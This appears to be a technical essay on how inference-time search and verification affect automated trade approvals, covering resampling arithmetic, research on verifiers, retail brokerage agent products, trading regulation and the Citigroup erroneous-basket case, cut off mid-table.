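# Search and verification at inference time in automated high-stakes decisions such as trade approval

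## How automated approvals work and where extra deliberation enters

In an automated approval, software decides, alone or with a person, whether a proposed action may take effect. Lenders use automated approvals for loan applications, card companies for payments, health insurers for claims, and brokers and investment funds for trades. For decades the software applied fixed rules and statistical scores, rejecting payments above a card's limit, for example, or loan applicants below a certain score. Since about 2022, developers of trading systems have also added large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can read news and company filings, propose a trade, and give reasons for or against it.

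Unlike a fixed rule, a language model can use more or less computation on a single case. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, produce ten answers instead of one, or review another model's answer. Researchers call this *inference-time computation*, meaning computation used on a decision after the model has been trained. It often improves answers in mathematics and programming, partly because a proof checker or software test can immediately separate good answers from bad ones. No comparable test exists for the quality of a trade, at least at the moment of approval, so it is unclear whether extra computation also improves trade approvals.

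### The path of one order

A small fund with $10 million might use a language model to read company filings. Suppose the model reads that a car parts maker has raised its sales forecast. This is the signal, a reason to expect the share price to move. The model turns the signal into a proposed trade, which must specify the security, the side (buy or sell), the quantity and usually the worst acceptable price. Here, it proposes buying 5,000 of the company's shares at no more than $40 each, for at most $200,000. The component that suggests the action is called the *proposer*.

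Before the order can leave the firm, ordinary code checks that there is enough cash, that the position would not exceed the fund's cap (say 3% of its assets), and that the company is not on the list of those the firm may not trade. US rules oblige brokers to run some of these checks before an order reaches an exchange. Nobody exercises judgement at this step, because whoever wrote the limits did so in advance. The order then goes to discretionary approval, where a portfolio manager, a risk officer or a second language model reviews it and the reasons for it, and approves or rejects it. If it is approved, the broker's routing software chooses a trading venue and may split the order, and the market determines the price and whether the order finds a seller. Finally, the firm records what it bought, the price, who approved the purchase and on what grounds.

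A *verifier* is whatever accepts or rejects a proposal before it takes effect, so the limit-checking code and the portfolio manager are both verifiers. Many orders skip some of these steps. For example, a private investor who has an idea and presses "buy" is both the proposer and the discretionary verifier.

Research systems follow roughly the same route. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveys 185 studies and describes a loop in which a reasoning module produces candidate actions, a planning or reflection step validates them, an execution module turns them into orders under risk constraints, and the market's response feeds back into the next decision. Only 80 of the studies tested a system that issued trades and then dealt with the results, whether in simulation, on past data or in a real market. Of those 80, 47 reported explicit transaction costs. Readers cannot tell whether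 the profits in the other 33 would remain after the costs of executing the trades.

TradingAgents, described by Xiao and colleagues in 2024, gives nearly every step to language models. Analyst agents read prices, news, social media and company accounts. A bullish and a bearish researcher debate the analysts' findings, and a trader agent writes a proposal. Three risk agents (one risk-seeking, one cautious and one neutral) then debate the proposal, and a manager agent approves or rejects the result. Xia and colleagues classify the design as a hierarchy of roles, and it closely resembles an investment firm's organisation chart. But the risk team and the manager are language models with different instructions, whereas a real firm would have separate people and separate code. Their job titles alone are not a good reason to assume they are as independent as their counterparts in a firm.

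The same steps appear in a commercial product from Robinhood, a US brokerage for private investors, which lets customers connect their own agents to its platform. Its help page *Trading with your agent* describes separate functions for checking whether a share is tradable, simulating an order and returning warnings, placing an order, and retrieving past orders. The page mentions no requirement to simulate an order before placing it. Robinhood's servers presumably refuse an order that the customer cannot pay for, whether or not the agent simulated it first. Any further checking depends on how the agent works and what the customer told it to do.

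### Three questions an approval can ask

Reviewing the order for 5,000 shares could mean checking whether it obeys the rules, whether the facts behind it are right, or whether it is a good trade. People tend to call all three "approval", which causes a good deal of confusion about what extra deliberation can achieve.

Anyone with the account data and the rule book can check now whether the trade obeys the rules on position limits, cash and restricted lists. For example, the $200,000 trade is 2% of the fund, which is below the cap. Vaguer rules, such as a duty to act in a customer's best interest, don't reduce to arithmetic.

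Checking the facts takes more work. The proposer claimed that the parts maker had raised its forecast, but the model may have misread the company's filing, used last year's, or made the number up. A verifier can settle the matter by finding the right filing and correctly reading whether it contains the higher forecast. This works only when a record exists to check the claim against, which is not the case for a takeover rumour, for example.

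Whether it is a good trade is something nobody can look up. The result arrives days or months later, and most of it reflects events that had nothing to do with the quality of the decision. Suppose that trades of a certain kind earn 10 basis points on average after costs (a basis point is one hundredth of one percent) and that single results scatter around this average with a standard deviation of 200 basis points. These are invented numbers, though not outlandish ones. If the results follow a bell curve, a trade of this kind makes money about 52% of the time and loses money the other 48%. To distinguish the average from zero at two standard errors, one needs

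n = (2 × 200 / 10)² = 1,600

independent trades, and trades made in the same market in the same month are rarely independent. A fund that approves one such trade a day would wait more than six years to learn whether its approvals were any good, by which time it would surely have replaced the model.

Extra inference-time computation on rules or facts moves the verifier towards an answer that already exists. When the verifier judges the merit of a trade, extra computation produces a longer argument and perhaps a better forecast, but a reader can't tell from the argument whether the forecast improved, and the profit on that one trade is little evidence.

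Approvals of credit, card payments and medical claims combine the same three questions, although the proposer is often an applicant, a shopper or a clinic rather than a machine. They differ in how soon mistakes become known and who is harmed by them. A lender sees repayment over years, and only from the people it accepted. A card company learns of much of its fraud within weeks, from customers. A medical claim depends mainly on the policy and the patient's file, and a wrong refusal harms the patient.

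### What the two kinds of error cost

A *false approval* occurs when the verifier accepts a proposal it should have stopped, and a *false rejection* occurs when it stops one it should have accepted. Both errors have to be judged by what the verifier could have known at the time. Otherwise, every losing trade would count as a false approval, including the 48% in the example above.

The two errors rarely cost the same. The *cost ratio*, written λ here, is the loss from one false approval divided by the gain from one correct approval. Let p be the *approval precision*, the share of accepted proposals that deserved acceptance. Measured in units of the gain from one correct approval, the average accepted proposal is then worth

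p − (1 − p)λ,

which is positive only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a cost ratio of 1, a precision just above one half will do. With a cost ratio of 20 the verifier needs about 95%, and with 100 it needs 99%.

Suppose 1,000 proposals come in, 800 of them sound, and the verifier wrongly stops 5% of the sound ones and wrongly passes 10% of the unsound ones. It approves 760 sound proposals and 20 unsound ones, for a precision of 97.4%. At a cost ratio of 20, the firm gains 760 − 400 = 360 units, compared with 800 − 4,000 = −3,200 if it had approved everything. The 40 false rejections count only as missed gains. Above a cost ratio of 38, the firm would lose money with this verifier and would do better not to trade at all.

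Cost ratios on a trading desk vary with the type of error. An order with an extra zero in the quantity, or one based on an invented earnings figure, can lose many times what a sound order earns, while a mediocre choice of stock loses about as much as a good one earns. The errors with the highest cost ratios will therefore often be errors of rule or fact, which a verifier can check. That is some reason to use extra computation on those checks first, before extending the debate about whether the stock is cheap.

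### Three ways to spend more on a decision

A firm can let one component *reason longer* before it produces a decision. For example, the risk officer's model might write three pages on the parts maker instead of three lines. This takes more time and costs more money, because each step builds on the last and they have to run in sequence.

A firm can generate more proposals and select among them, which is called *search*. The proposer might suggest ten versions of the trade, with different sizes, prices or companies, and send on the one that looks best. It can generate all ten in parallel, so computing costs rise about tenfold but the wait hardly changes. With more proposals, the outcome depends more on the method used to select among them.

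An approval system can also *add checks*, such as a program that recomputes the position size, a second model that looks for the forecast in the filing, or a human reviewer. An added check is useful to the extent that it catches errors the earlier ones miss. TradingAgents uses both longer reasoning, in its debates, and added checks, by its risk team and manager. It submits only one proposal at a time for approval.

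The three forms of extra deliberation suit different questions. One line of code can settle whether 5,000 shares at $40 breach a 3% cap, and a page of reasoning from a language model would add expense and a chance of error. For a question about what the filing contains, a check that opens the filing should work better than any amount of reflection from memory. All three forms are plausible only for judging the merit of the trade, where evidence is hardest to find.

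Computation also costs money, and retail trading customers have begun to pay for it. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, describes the agents that Robinhood built into its own app in late September. Customers choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The cheaper GPT-6 Luna is free until the end of the year, and for the others Robinhood passes on the standard charge per token (a fragment of a word). Company executives expect the cost to be negligible for most transactions, which is probably right for short orders. But one of the instructions in Roberts's article is to buy $200 of Ford stock. An advantage of 10 basis points on that order is worth 20 cents, and an agent that read a few filings and reasoned at length could spend more than that on tokens.

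### What brokerages leave to the customer

Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026, at first for shares only. An agent trades from a separate account and can lose only the money the customer puts there, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts. The Information reported more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, used largely for experiments. Roberts reports over 150,000 by late September, about half a percent of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers. He adds that agents "are transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times per account, so the figure very likely includes price look-ups and other requests as well as orders.

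For agents that customers bring along, Robinhood promises a preview of each order "when appropriate", but it warns on its help page that an agent instructed to act without asking can trade without any confirmation. Customers can therefore remove this check. For agents inside the app, the accounts differ. Roberts describes confirmation as something users can opt for, whereas Robinhood says in *Put institutional power to work* that approvals are "turned on by default". The company is the better authority on its own settings, although its page is undated and the setting may have changed. The default will matter less once customers use Loops, a feature for continuous or scheduled trading that the same page lists as coming soon, because a strategy that trades while its owner sleeps can't wait for the owner's approval.

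Public, a rival brokerage that began rolling out its agents on 31 March, moves the approval to an earlier point. In the process that *Public.com Launches AI Investing Agents* describes, the customer states a task in plain language, the software proposes a workflow with triggers and conditions, and the customer refines it and clicks "create agent", after which it runs automatically. SoFi's Composer, launched in late June, seems to be similar. It runs on rules that the customer sets and can test on past data before activation, according to a story by the comparison site Finder, carried by WSB-TV. In both cases the customer judges once, at the start, whether the strategy is any good, perhaps with the help of a backtest. After that the software only has to check whether the conditions hold, which is much easier, but the market may have changed since the customer made that judgement.

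Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, has its customers approve a budget. SiliconANGLE's *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (2026) reports that users of the product, launched on 11 June, connect an account and set spending limits, after which the agent can transact. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade* adds that customers can keep the agent in an isolated account and cap transactions and withdrawals. A budget limits losses from false approvals but doesn't make them less likely. That limit is valuable if the agent would otherwise have access to everything. Robinhood's virtual credit card for agents combines a spending limit with optional approval of every purchase.

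Anderson (2026), a lawyer, distinguishes in *AI, Cybersecurity And Digital Assets* between telling one of these products to buy a set quantity at a set price, which may only make an existing order process easier to use, and telling it to develop and execute a strategy based on overnight news. In the first case, the customer still proposes the trade and the agent just enters it. In the second, the agent proposes the trade, and if the customer has switched confirmation off, no person judges the individual trade before it happens.

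Robinhood's terms place the responsibility for all of this on the customer. The company states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the outside agents. On 23 June 2026, a group of House Democrats asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, about such disclaimers. The letter from Foster and Sherman (2026) has seven signatures, while the press release from the Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (2026), names eight members. The letter's 13 questions include whether the SEC has required or recommended guardrails such as position limits, order-size limits, trade approval procedures and transaction logs. They also include whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of any of its duties, and whether the SEC has assessed the risk of agents acting on hallucinated,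 outdated or manipulated information. Foster and Sherman also worry that agents trained on similar data might trade the same way at once, which a verifier could not detect by examining one order at a time.

They asked for written answers by 31 July. On 13 August, the personal blog elmerdata.ai could find no public reply. SEC officials' statements about AI before and since are more general. FedScoop's *SEC chair considers ‘innovation exemption’ for in-house AI testing* reports that in February the chairman, Paul Atkins, told senators who asked about agents at banks and brokers that "people are still experimenting". The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* notes that FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, had listed agents that act without human approval among the risks in its 2026 report. In October, according to *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not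 To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026), the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told investment advisers not to wait for guidance, which might come "too limited and too late".

On 23 October the SEC's examiners published their priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. According to National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* (2026), these include whether firms' controls match what they tell investors and whether their algorithms produce recommendations that fit the investor's profile. It is unclear how far these priorities apply to an order that a customer's own agent proposed. Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting an agent to be financial advice, and sees a customer who follows one as being in much the same situation as someone who asked a friend.

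## Searching for a proposal that passes the check

A fund that has its proposer write ten versions of a trade still has to choose one. Developers use several selection procedures, which place quite different requirements on the verifier.

### Five ways to search

In *best-of-N selection*, the proposer generates N candidates, the verifier scores each one, and the candidate with the highest score goes forward. The proposer might suggest buying 5,000 shares of the car parts maker, or 500, or shares in a competitor, and a scoring model might rate each idea from 0 to 100. The scores have to be comparable with one another but needn't mean anything in absolute terms. Even if all ten trades in a batch are bad, one will still score highest and go forward, so the fund also needs a minimum score to allow "no trade" as a result.

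Iyengar (2026) proves in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that as the number of candidates grows, the chance that the highest-scoring one is correct approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest scores. Those candidates might be excellent, or they might share some feature that the verifier overrates. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, selecting by a score that combines many weak verifiers gave 86–93% correct answers, compared with about 81% for selection by model judges. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the same score gave about 43%, worse than a single call to a judge (46–49%).

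*Majority voting* needs no verifier. The model answers the question several times and the system takes the most common answer. This works only if several runs can give the same answer. Ten runs can produce a majority for or against buying the parts maker, but they will rarely agree on the quantity and the price. If the model's most common answer is wrong, voting selects it. In Iyengar's data for Llama-3-8B, at least one sample was correct on 98% of the mathematics problems, but the majority answer was correct on only about 43%.

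In *resampling*, the proposer submits one candidate at a time until the verifier accepts one or the budget runs out. The verifier only has to accept or reject each candidate, but it must do so without seeing the alternatives.

*Tree search* builds a candidate in steps. For a trade, the steps might be the facts from the filing, an earnings estimate, a fair price and then a quantity. The system generates several versions of each step, drops the ones with low scores and continues from the others. The verifier therefore has to score unfinished work, and its errors can compound. If it steers the search down a wrong branch 3% of the time at each of ten steps, about 26% of searches take at least one wrong branch. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* reports that seemingly harmless errors in a learned step verifier can compound into catastrophic failures, and examines whether better procedures that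 backtrack can help.

The last procedure is *revision after critique*, in which the verifier explains what is wrong and the proposer rewrites the candidate. In *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026), the system uses the verifier's detailed judgements to generate further candidates and then selects again. A useful critique has to identify the specific error, for example that the forecast comes from last year's filing. A general comment such as "the position looks risky" gives the proposer little information about what to change. The proposer may also delete the sentence the verifier objected to and keep the trade, so the verifier should check the revised proposal as thoroughly as the original.

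### Approval precision over several attempts

Resampling is the easiest procedure to analyse, and it is also what happens when an agent responds to a rejection by trying again. Suppose a proposal is good with probability p, and the verifier accepts good proposals at rate t and bad ones at rate f. A share pt of all proposals is then good and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is bad and accepted. The approval precision, which the earlier break-even formula called p and which is q from here on, is

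q = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct proposals (t = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1). If the proposer is right 60% of the time, the verifier's precision, the share of accepted proposals that are correct, is 0.54/0.58, or 93%. If the proposer is right only 10% of the time, the precision falls to 0.09/0.18, or 50%. A verifier's precision therefore has to be reported together with the proposer it was measured on.

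Let s be the denominator, the chance that the verifier accepts a given proposal. If all cases are alike and the attempts are independent, the chance that up to N attempts end in a correct approval is

q × (1 − (1 − s)^N),

a formula that Iyengar derives as a special case of a more general one. More attempts push the second factor towards 1 and leave q where it was. A rejection also teaches the fund nothing, since the next accepted proposal is exactly as likely to be good as the first would have been. A fund in this position should keep resampling until something passes, as long as computation is cheap, or never start. It should not start if q is below λ/(1 + λ), the break-even precision at cost ratio λ.

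Real cases differ in difficulty. Suppose that 80% of a fund's cases are easy, with p = 0.6, that 20% are hard, with p = 0.1, and that nobody can tell them apart in advance. The verifier has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 on both. On the first attempt it rejects 42% of proposals for easy cases and 82% for hard ones, so hard cases make up a growing share of those still open. For 1,000 cases, the figures change as follows, with gains in units of one correct approval.

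| Attempt | Cases still open | Hard cases among them | Good approvals | Bad approvals | Precision | Gain at cost ratio 6 | Gain at cost ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | +150 | −50 |
| 2 | 500 | 33% | 196 | 28 | 0.87 | +27 | −86 |
| 3 | 276 | 49% | 88 | 18 | 0.83 | −18 | −89 |
| 4 | 170 | 65% | 42 | 12 | 0.77 | −32 | −81 |

At a cost ratio of 6, the break-even precision is 6/7, or about 0.857, so only the first two attempts are profitable. A fund that stops after two attempts gains 177 units. If it resamples until every case has an accepted proposal, it loses 86 units, even if computation is free. At a cost ratio of 10, the fund needs a precision of 0.909, and even the first attempt falls short of that.

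In this example, even a rough idea of which cases are hard would help the fund more than any number of extra attempts. Precision on the easy cases is 93% at every attempt, so the fund could resample them indefinitely and gain about 193 units even at a cost ratio of 10. At a cost ratio of 6, it would gain about 414 instead of 177.

In trading, the hardest case is a day with no trade worth making. On such a day p is zero, so any proposal the verifier approves is a false approval. An agent instructed to keep searching until it finds an acceptable trade will produce quite a few of these.

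### Resampling programs until they pass the tests

The argument comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, who tested it on code. HumanEval and MBPP contain short programming tasks, each with a few tests written by people. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many more tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the extended ones as the standard for correctness. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+.

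In one of the false approvals, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. The program returned them but also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. This limits what a firm can achieve by running a cheap model many times. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted programs are, resampling the weak model cannot make it as accurate. Several models in the study could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many times they were run.

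Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a cost to false approvals. They generated 200 programs per task, shuffled their order 1,000 times, and recorded the average reward after each number of attempts, treating computation as free. At a cost ratio of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models compared. This was because, as in the table above, most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, and the easy ones were finished after a few attempts.

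The paper's appendix models this with two levels of difficulty. For Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy (the model solves them 87% of the time) and 42% are hard (13%), and the tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. About 84% of the programs accepted at the first attempt are therefore right, so even the first attempt is worthwhile only if the harm from accepting a wrong program is at most about 5 times the benefit of accepting a right one. When the harm is 10 times the benefit, the best number of attempts is zero for almost all the models examined.

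The low numbers warrant some caution. For the Code Llama and Command models, errors rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best number was far higher, especially at low cost ratios. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive explanation for the difference. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would solve most of these tasks easily. The limit on precision follows from the arithmetic and applies in any domain where f is above zero, but the best number of attempts has to be measured again for each proposer, verifier and set of cases.

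In a later analysis of the same data, Iyengar calculated f, the share of *wrong* programs that pass, for 17 models on HumanEval+. It rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had measured a different quantity, the share of *passing* programs that are wrong. That share can fall as models improve even while f rises, because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, and the ones it does write are presumably near misses. A fund that replaces its proposer with a better model should therefore measure its verifier again, since the old value of f may be much too low.

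### How strict the verifier should be

Many verifiers produce a score, and the firm chooses the score at which a proposal passes. Raising this threshold lowers f, which is the purpose, but it also lowers t. A plot of t against f for every possible threshold is the verifier's *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic, a name from radar engineering). Rearranging the precision formula shows which part of the curve matters:

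q = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × (f/t)).

For a given proposer, precision depends only on the ratio of t to f. The verifier's overall acceptance rate affects how many attempts the search needs, and therefore how much computation it uses.

With unlimited attempts, the firm can set a very strict threshold and wait for a proposal that passes. The accuracy it can reach this way therefore depends on the slope of the ROC curve near the origin, where the verifier rejects almost everything, as *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows. The paper also proves that resampling beats best-of-N selection for the same amount of computation, although both approach the same limit. It shows that how either method performs with a lot of computation generally can't be predicted from how it performs with a little. A firm that has tried its system with four samples per decision therefore can't extrapolate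 to 400. It would have to know how the verifier behaves at its strictest settings, where it accepts few proposals and data are scarce.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) expresses the loss from an imperfect verifier through t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index, and confirms that resampling takes 1/s attempts on average. If there is no limit on how far the selected answers may differ from the proposer's usual output, the paper's formula for the loss reduces to 1 − q. But the index is a poor guide for choosing between verifiers when false approvals are expensive. In the hard cases from before, where p = 0.1, a verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 has the same index, 0.8, as one with t = 0.81 and f = 0.01. The first needs 5.6 attempts on average and reaches a precision of 50%, while the second needs 11.1 attempts and reaches 90%. At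 a cost ratio of 8, only the second makes money.

Mukherjee and colleagues mainly study systems that limit how far selection may move away from what the proposer would normally produce. As this limit loosens, the gap between the system's result and the best permitted result first widens, because the best permitted result improves faster than what the system achieves with an imperfect verifier. The gap may then narrow if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally it stays constant. They also analyse procedures that draw a batch of candidates at once and return one even when the verifier has accepted none. That may be reasonable for a chatbot, which has to give some answer, but an approval system should return nothing in that case.

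### More samples or more checks

So far the checks have been free. If the verifier is a person or a slow model, the firm has to decide which proposals deserve a check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, study a system with a cheap score and an expensive verifier, and prove that the cheapest policy is to check a proposal exactly when its chance of passing exceeds some threshold τ. To find τ, the firm needs the cost of generating and scoring a proposal, the cost of a check, and the distribution of h, the chance of passing at a given score. The threshold solves

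(cost of a check) × average of max(h − τ, 0) = τ × (cost of a proposal).

For example, suppose a proposal costs 1 unit and a check costs 10, and the score divides proposals into two equal groups with a 40% and a 5% chance of passing. The equation becomes 5 × (0.4 − τ) = τ, so τ is one third. The firm therefore checks only the 40% group and spends an average of 30 units per success. Checking every proposal would raise that average to about 49.

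In practice, the firm doesn't know these chances. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose a method, ADAP, that gradually increases both the number of proposals and the number of checks, always checking the highest scores first. At the same success rate, the best policy with fixed numbers needed 2.9 times as much compute as ADAP on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. Two assumptions make the method less useful for trading. The first is that the verifier's verdict is the truth, which rules out false approvals by definition. The second is that every case has a proposal that would pass, so without an additional stopping rule, the method would search forever on a day with nothing worth buying.

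Iyengar allows for verifiers that make mistakes. His method, SPLIT, starts with a pilot set of tasks, each with several sampled answers (typically 8 to 64) labeled as correct or incorrect. It uses the pilot to estimate how difficulty varies and how often the verifier errs, then chooses the models, the number of samples and the number or strictness of the checks. On new tasks, versions of SPLIT came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

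The benefit of repeating the check also varied. On GPQA, taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised success by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500 it changed almost nothing, because many wrong answers pass most of the judge calls. According to Iyengar, extra calls lower the attainable precision exactly when they raise f by a larger factor than t. Across the MATH-500 data, nine calls raised f by about 5%, from 0.507 to 0.534, and t by under 3%, from 0.931 to 0.955.

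His measure of success doesn't suit approvals, though, because it treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. In his software repair results, adding the verifier with a single attempt per issue lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and there was no second attempt. SPLIT therefore uses no verifier when there is only one attempt. At a cost ratio of 1, using the verifier would almost certainly be better. It loses 7.4 correct repairs per 100 issues, so it is worth using if it rejects more than 7.4 of the 67.5 wrong ones, which any verifier better than chance would do.

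A search budget must also be divided among many cases. If each attempt at a case succeeds with probability p, one can value attempt k + 1 in advance at p(1 − p)^k, the chance that it is the first to succeed. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) explains that this value is greatest at p = 1/(k + 1). It is small for easy cases, which earlier attempts have probably solved, and for hopeless ones. Yet at least 13 of the 221 papers in Bae's survey give the hardest cases the most attempts. The best such rule captured half or more of the possible gain over an equal division on problems that a model mostly solves, but at most 13% on hard problems.

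A verifier lets the system drop each case once it is solved and move on. Bae raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27% by using a related model's record on the same problems as a guide. Without such a record, no method beat simply taking turns. Bae limits the finding to problems that recur, but a fund rarely faces the same decision twice.

His experiments with faulty verifiers carry over more easily. When the verifier wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers, the gain stayed about the same or grew. Wrongly accepting 2% of incorrect answers cut the gain by about 40%, and accepting 5% almost eliminated it. This is unsurprising given the precision formula, because average success rates on these problems were between 1% and 9%. With p = 0.05 and f = 0.05, even a verifier that never rejects a correct answer has a precision of only 51%.

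### Where checking is easier than finding

Search works better when a firm can check an answer with far less work than it takes to find one. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) examined this for web research in *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*. Their main test was BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions with obscure answers. One question asks for a video game from 1992 and lists several facts about other games in the same series. Finding the game may take dozens of searches, but once somebody suggests a title, each fact is easy to look up. The model GLM-4.5 made about 75 search-tool calls to propose an answer and 18 to check one.

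Zeng and colleagues started with eight attempts per question and a majority vote, which gave 35.7% correct answers. Increasing to 32 attempts added about 560 calls per question and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Having a verifier look up the original eight answers, and weighting the votes by its confidence, added only about 100 calls and raised accuracy to 45%. The test used only 100 questions, so the difference in accuracy between the two methods is about four questions and could be luck. The difference in the number of calls is too large to be luck, and a second model showed the same pattern. But the advantage shrinks on easier questions, such as those in the GAIA benchmark, where the model K2 needed 6.2 calls to find an answer and 5.8 to check it.

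In trade approval, facts are also easier to check than to find. A proposer may read hundreds of filings before it notices the parts maker's new forecast, but a verifier only has to open the filing that contains it. Judging whether the trade is a good one, however, is no easier for the verifier than for the proposer.

Olympiad mathematics is a harder test, because the verifier here was a fallible language model. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on NVIDIA's language model Nemotron 3 Ultra that took part in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It wrote proofs in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. For each problem, three versions of the model wrote a total of 384 proofs. Two of these versions then each judged every proof eight times. If a proof received full marks in all 16 judgements, the search ended after that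 round. Otherwise, the system took up to 16 of the best proofs, attached up to eight critiques to each, and generated 192 revisions. The search ran for at most eight rounds.

Moshkov and colleagues required unanimity because a false acceptance ends the search with an invalid proof, whereas a falsely rejected proof stays in the pool, where the system can improve it or fall back on it later. They tested the rule on 300 proofs, using a separate jury of three models from other companies as the standard. The percentages imply that the jury rated 123 of the proofs correct, which makes it possible to calculate the rule's precision.

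| Full marks required | Bad proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 92% |
| 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 63% |
| 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% | 65% |

The set contained unusually many difficult proofs with high scores, so these precisions would not hold for all the proofs that the system writes. Allowing two dissenting judgements more than doubles the number of good proofs accepted, from 23 to 50, but raises the number of bad ones from 2 to 30. With these numbers, the unanimous rule would be worth using as long as accepting a bad proof did no more than about 11 times as much harm as accepting a good one did good. For the relaxed rule, the limit would be only 1.7 times. The two bad proofs that passed the unanimous rule received full marks from every judge, and more judgements of the same kind wouldn't fix such shared errors.

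In the competition, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. The searches on those two ran until the deadline, which under the stopping rule implies that no proof had passed all 16 judgements. The system apparently submitted its highest-ranked proofs anyway, which is sensible in a contest that doesn't penalise wrong answers. If it had been free to decline, it would have submitted only the four correct proofs.

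A trading system can decline any trade that fails verification, and declining an ordinary stock purchase forfeits only the possible gain. In this respect, a strict rule suits trade approval better than it suits the olympiad.

Other features of the olympiad system are harder to copy. A false rejection can lose a trade for good, because an hour later the price of the parts maker's shares may already reflect the new forecast, whereas a correct proof stays valid. The system also used about 4,800 GPU-hours on six problems. Even at an assumed one dollar per GPU-hour, that would cost $800 per problem, four times the $200 that an advantage of 10 basis points earns on the fund's $200,000 order.

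Moshkov and colleagues could also measure how often their panel was wrong. A fund can do something similar for factual checks by planting errors in old proposals, such as a forecast from the wrong year, and counting how many its verifier misses. It can't do this with bad investment ideas, because it would first have to know which ideas are bad. For the merit of a trade, the fund would have to estimate t and f from profits and losses. Even showing whether the average trade makes money takes roughly the 1,600 independent trades calculated earlier.

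## Checks made of fixed rules and filed records

A *fixed-rule check* runs as ordinary code and always gives the same verdict on the same input, so repeating it adds nothing, whereas a model judge can give a different verdict on each call. Errors in a fixed-rule check come from the rule or from the data it receives, and a firm can test for both before any money is at stake. Securities regulators required such checks long before anyone connected a language model to a brokerage account.

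### The limits that trading rules demand

In 2010, the US SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with access to an exchange. These brokers must keep every customer, and themselves, within credit or capital limits that they set in advance. They must reject orders that fall outside price or size limits, either individually or combined over a short time, as well as orders that appear to be duplicates and orders in securities the customer may not trade. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself, so customers and their agents cannot switch them off. For a retail order, this duty may fall on the wholesaler that receives the order from the company whose app the customer uses, and not on that company.

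The EU's counterpart for firms that trade by algorithm is Delegated Regulation 2017/589, usually called RTS 6. It requires price collars (a range outside which the system blocks an order), a maximum value and volume per order, market and credit risk limits, and a cap on the number of messages sent to an exchange. A firm must also have a stop function that can cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable the strategy until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This last rule limits executed trades, but a fund could apply the same idea to an agent that keeps submitting proposals until one passes.

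RTS 6 also lets a firm send an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must first verify the order and a designated person must authorise it, so someone other than the trader has to review it.

Under both rules, each broker or trading firm decides for itself what counts as too large, and the regulator may later decide that it chose badly. These limits don't check the reasons for a trade, so the small fund's order for 5,000 shares of the car parts maker at $40 would pass them all even if its model had invented the higher sales forecast.

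### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The tool the desk could use to work out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade directly into the order system and typed 58 million into the index-unit field instead of the dollar field. Because one unit cost about $7,684, the system created 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

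The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the firm £27.8 million, and its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined the firm £33.9 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the basket passed through the firm's systems.

| Check | Orders affected | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits of $2 billion or 200 million shares per order | 58 | $248 billion | Stopped them |
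| Final confirmation box showing the total | 291 | $196 billion | Trader clicked "OK" |
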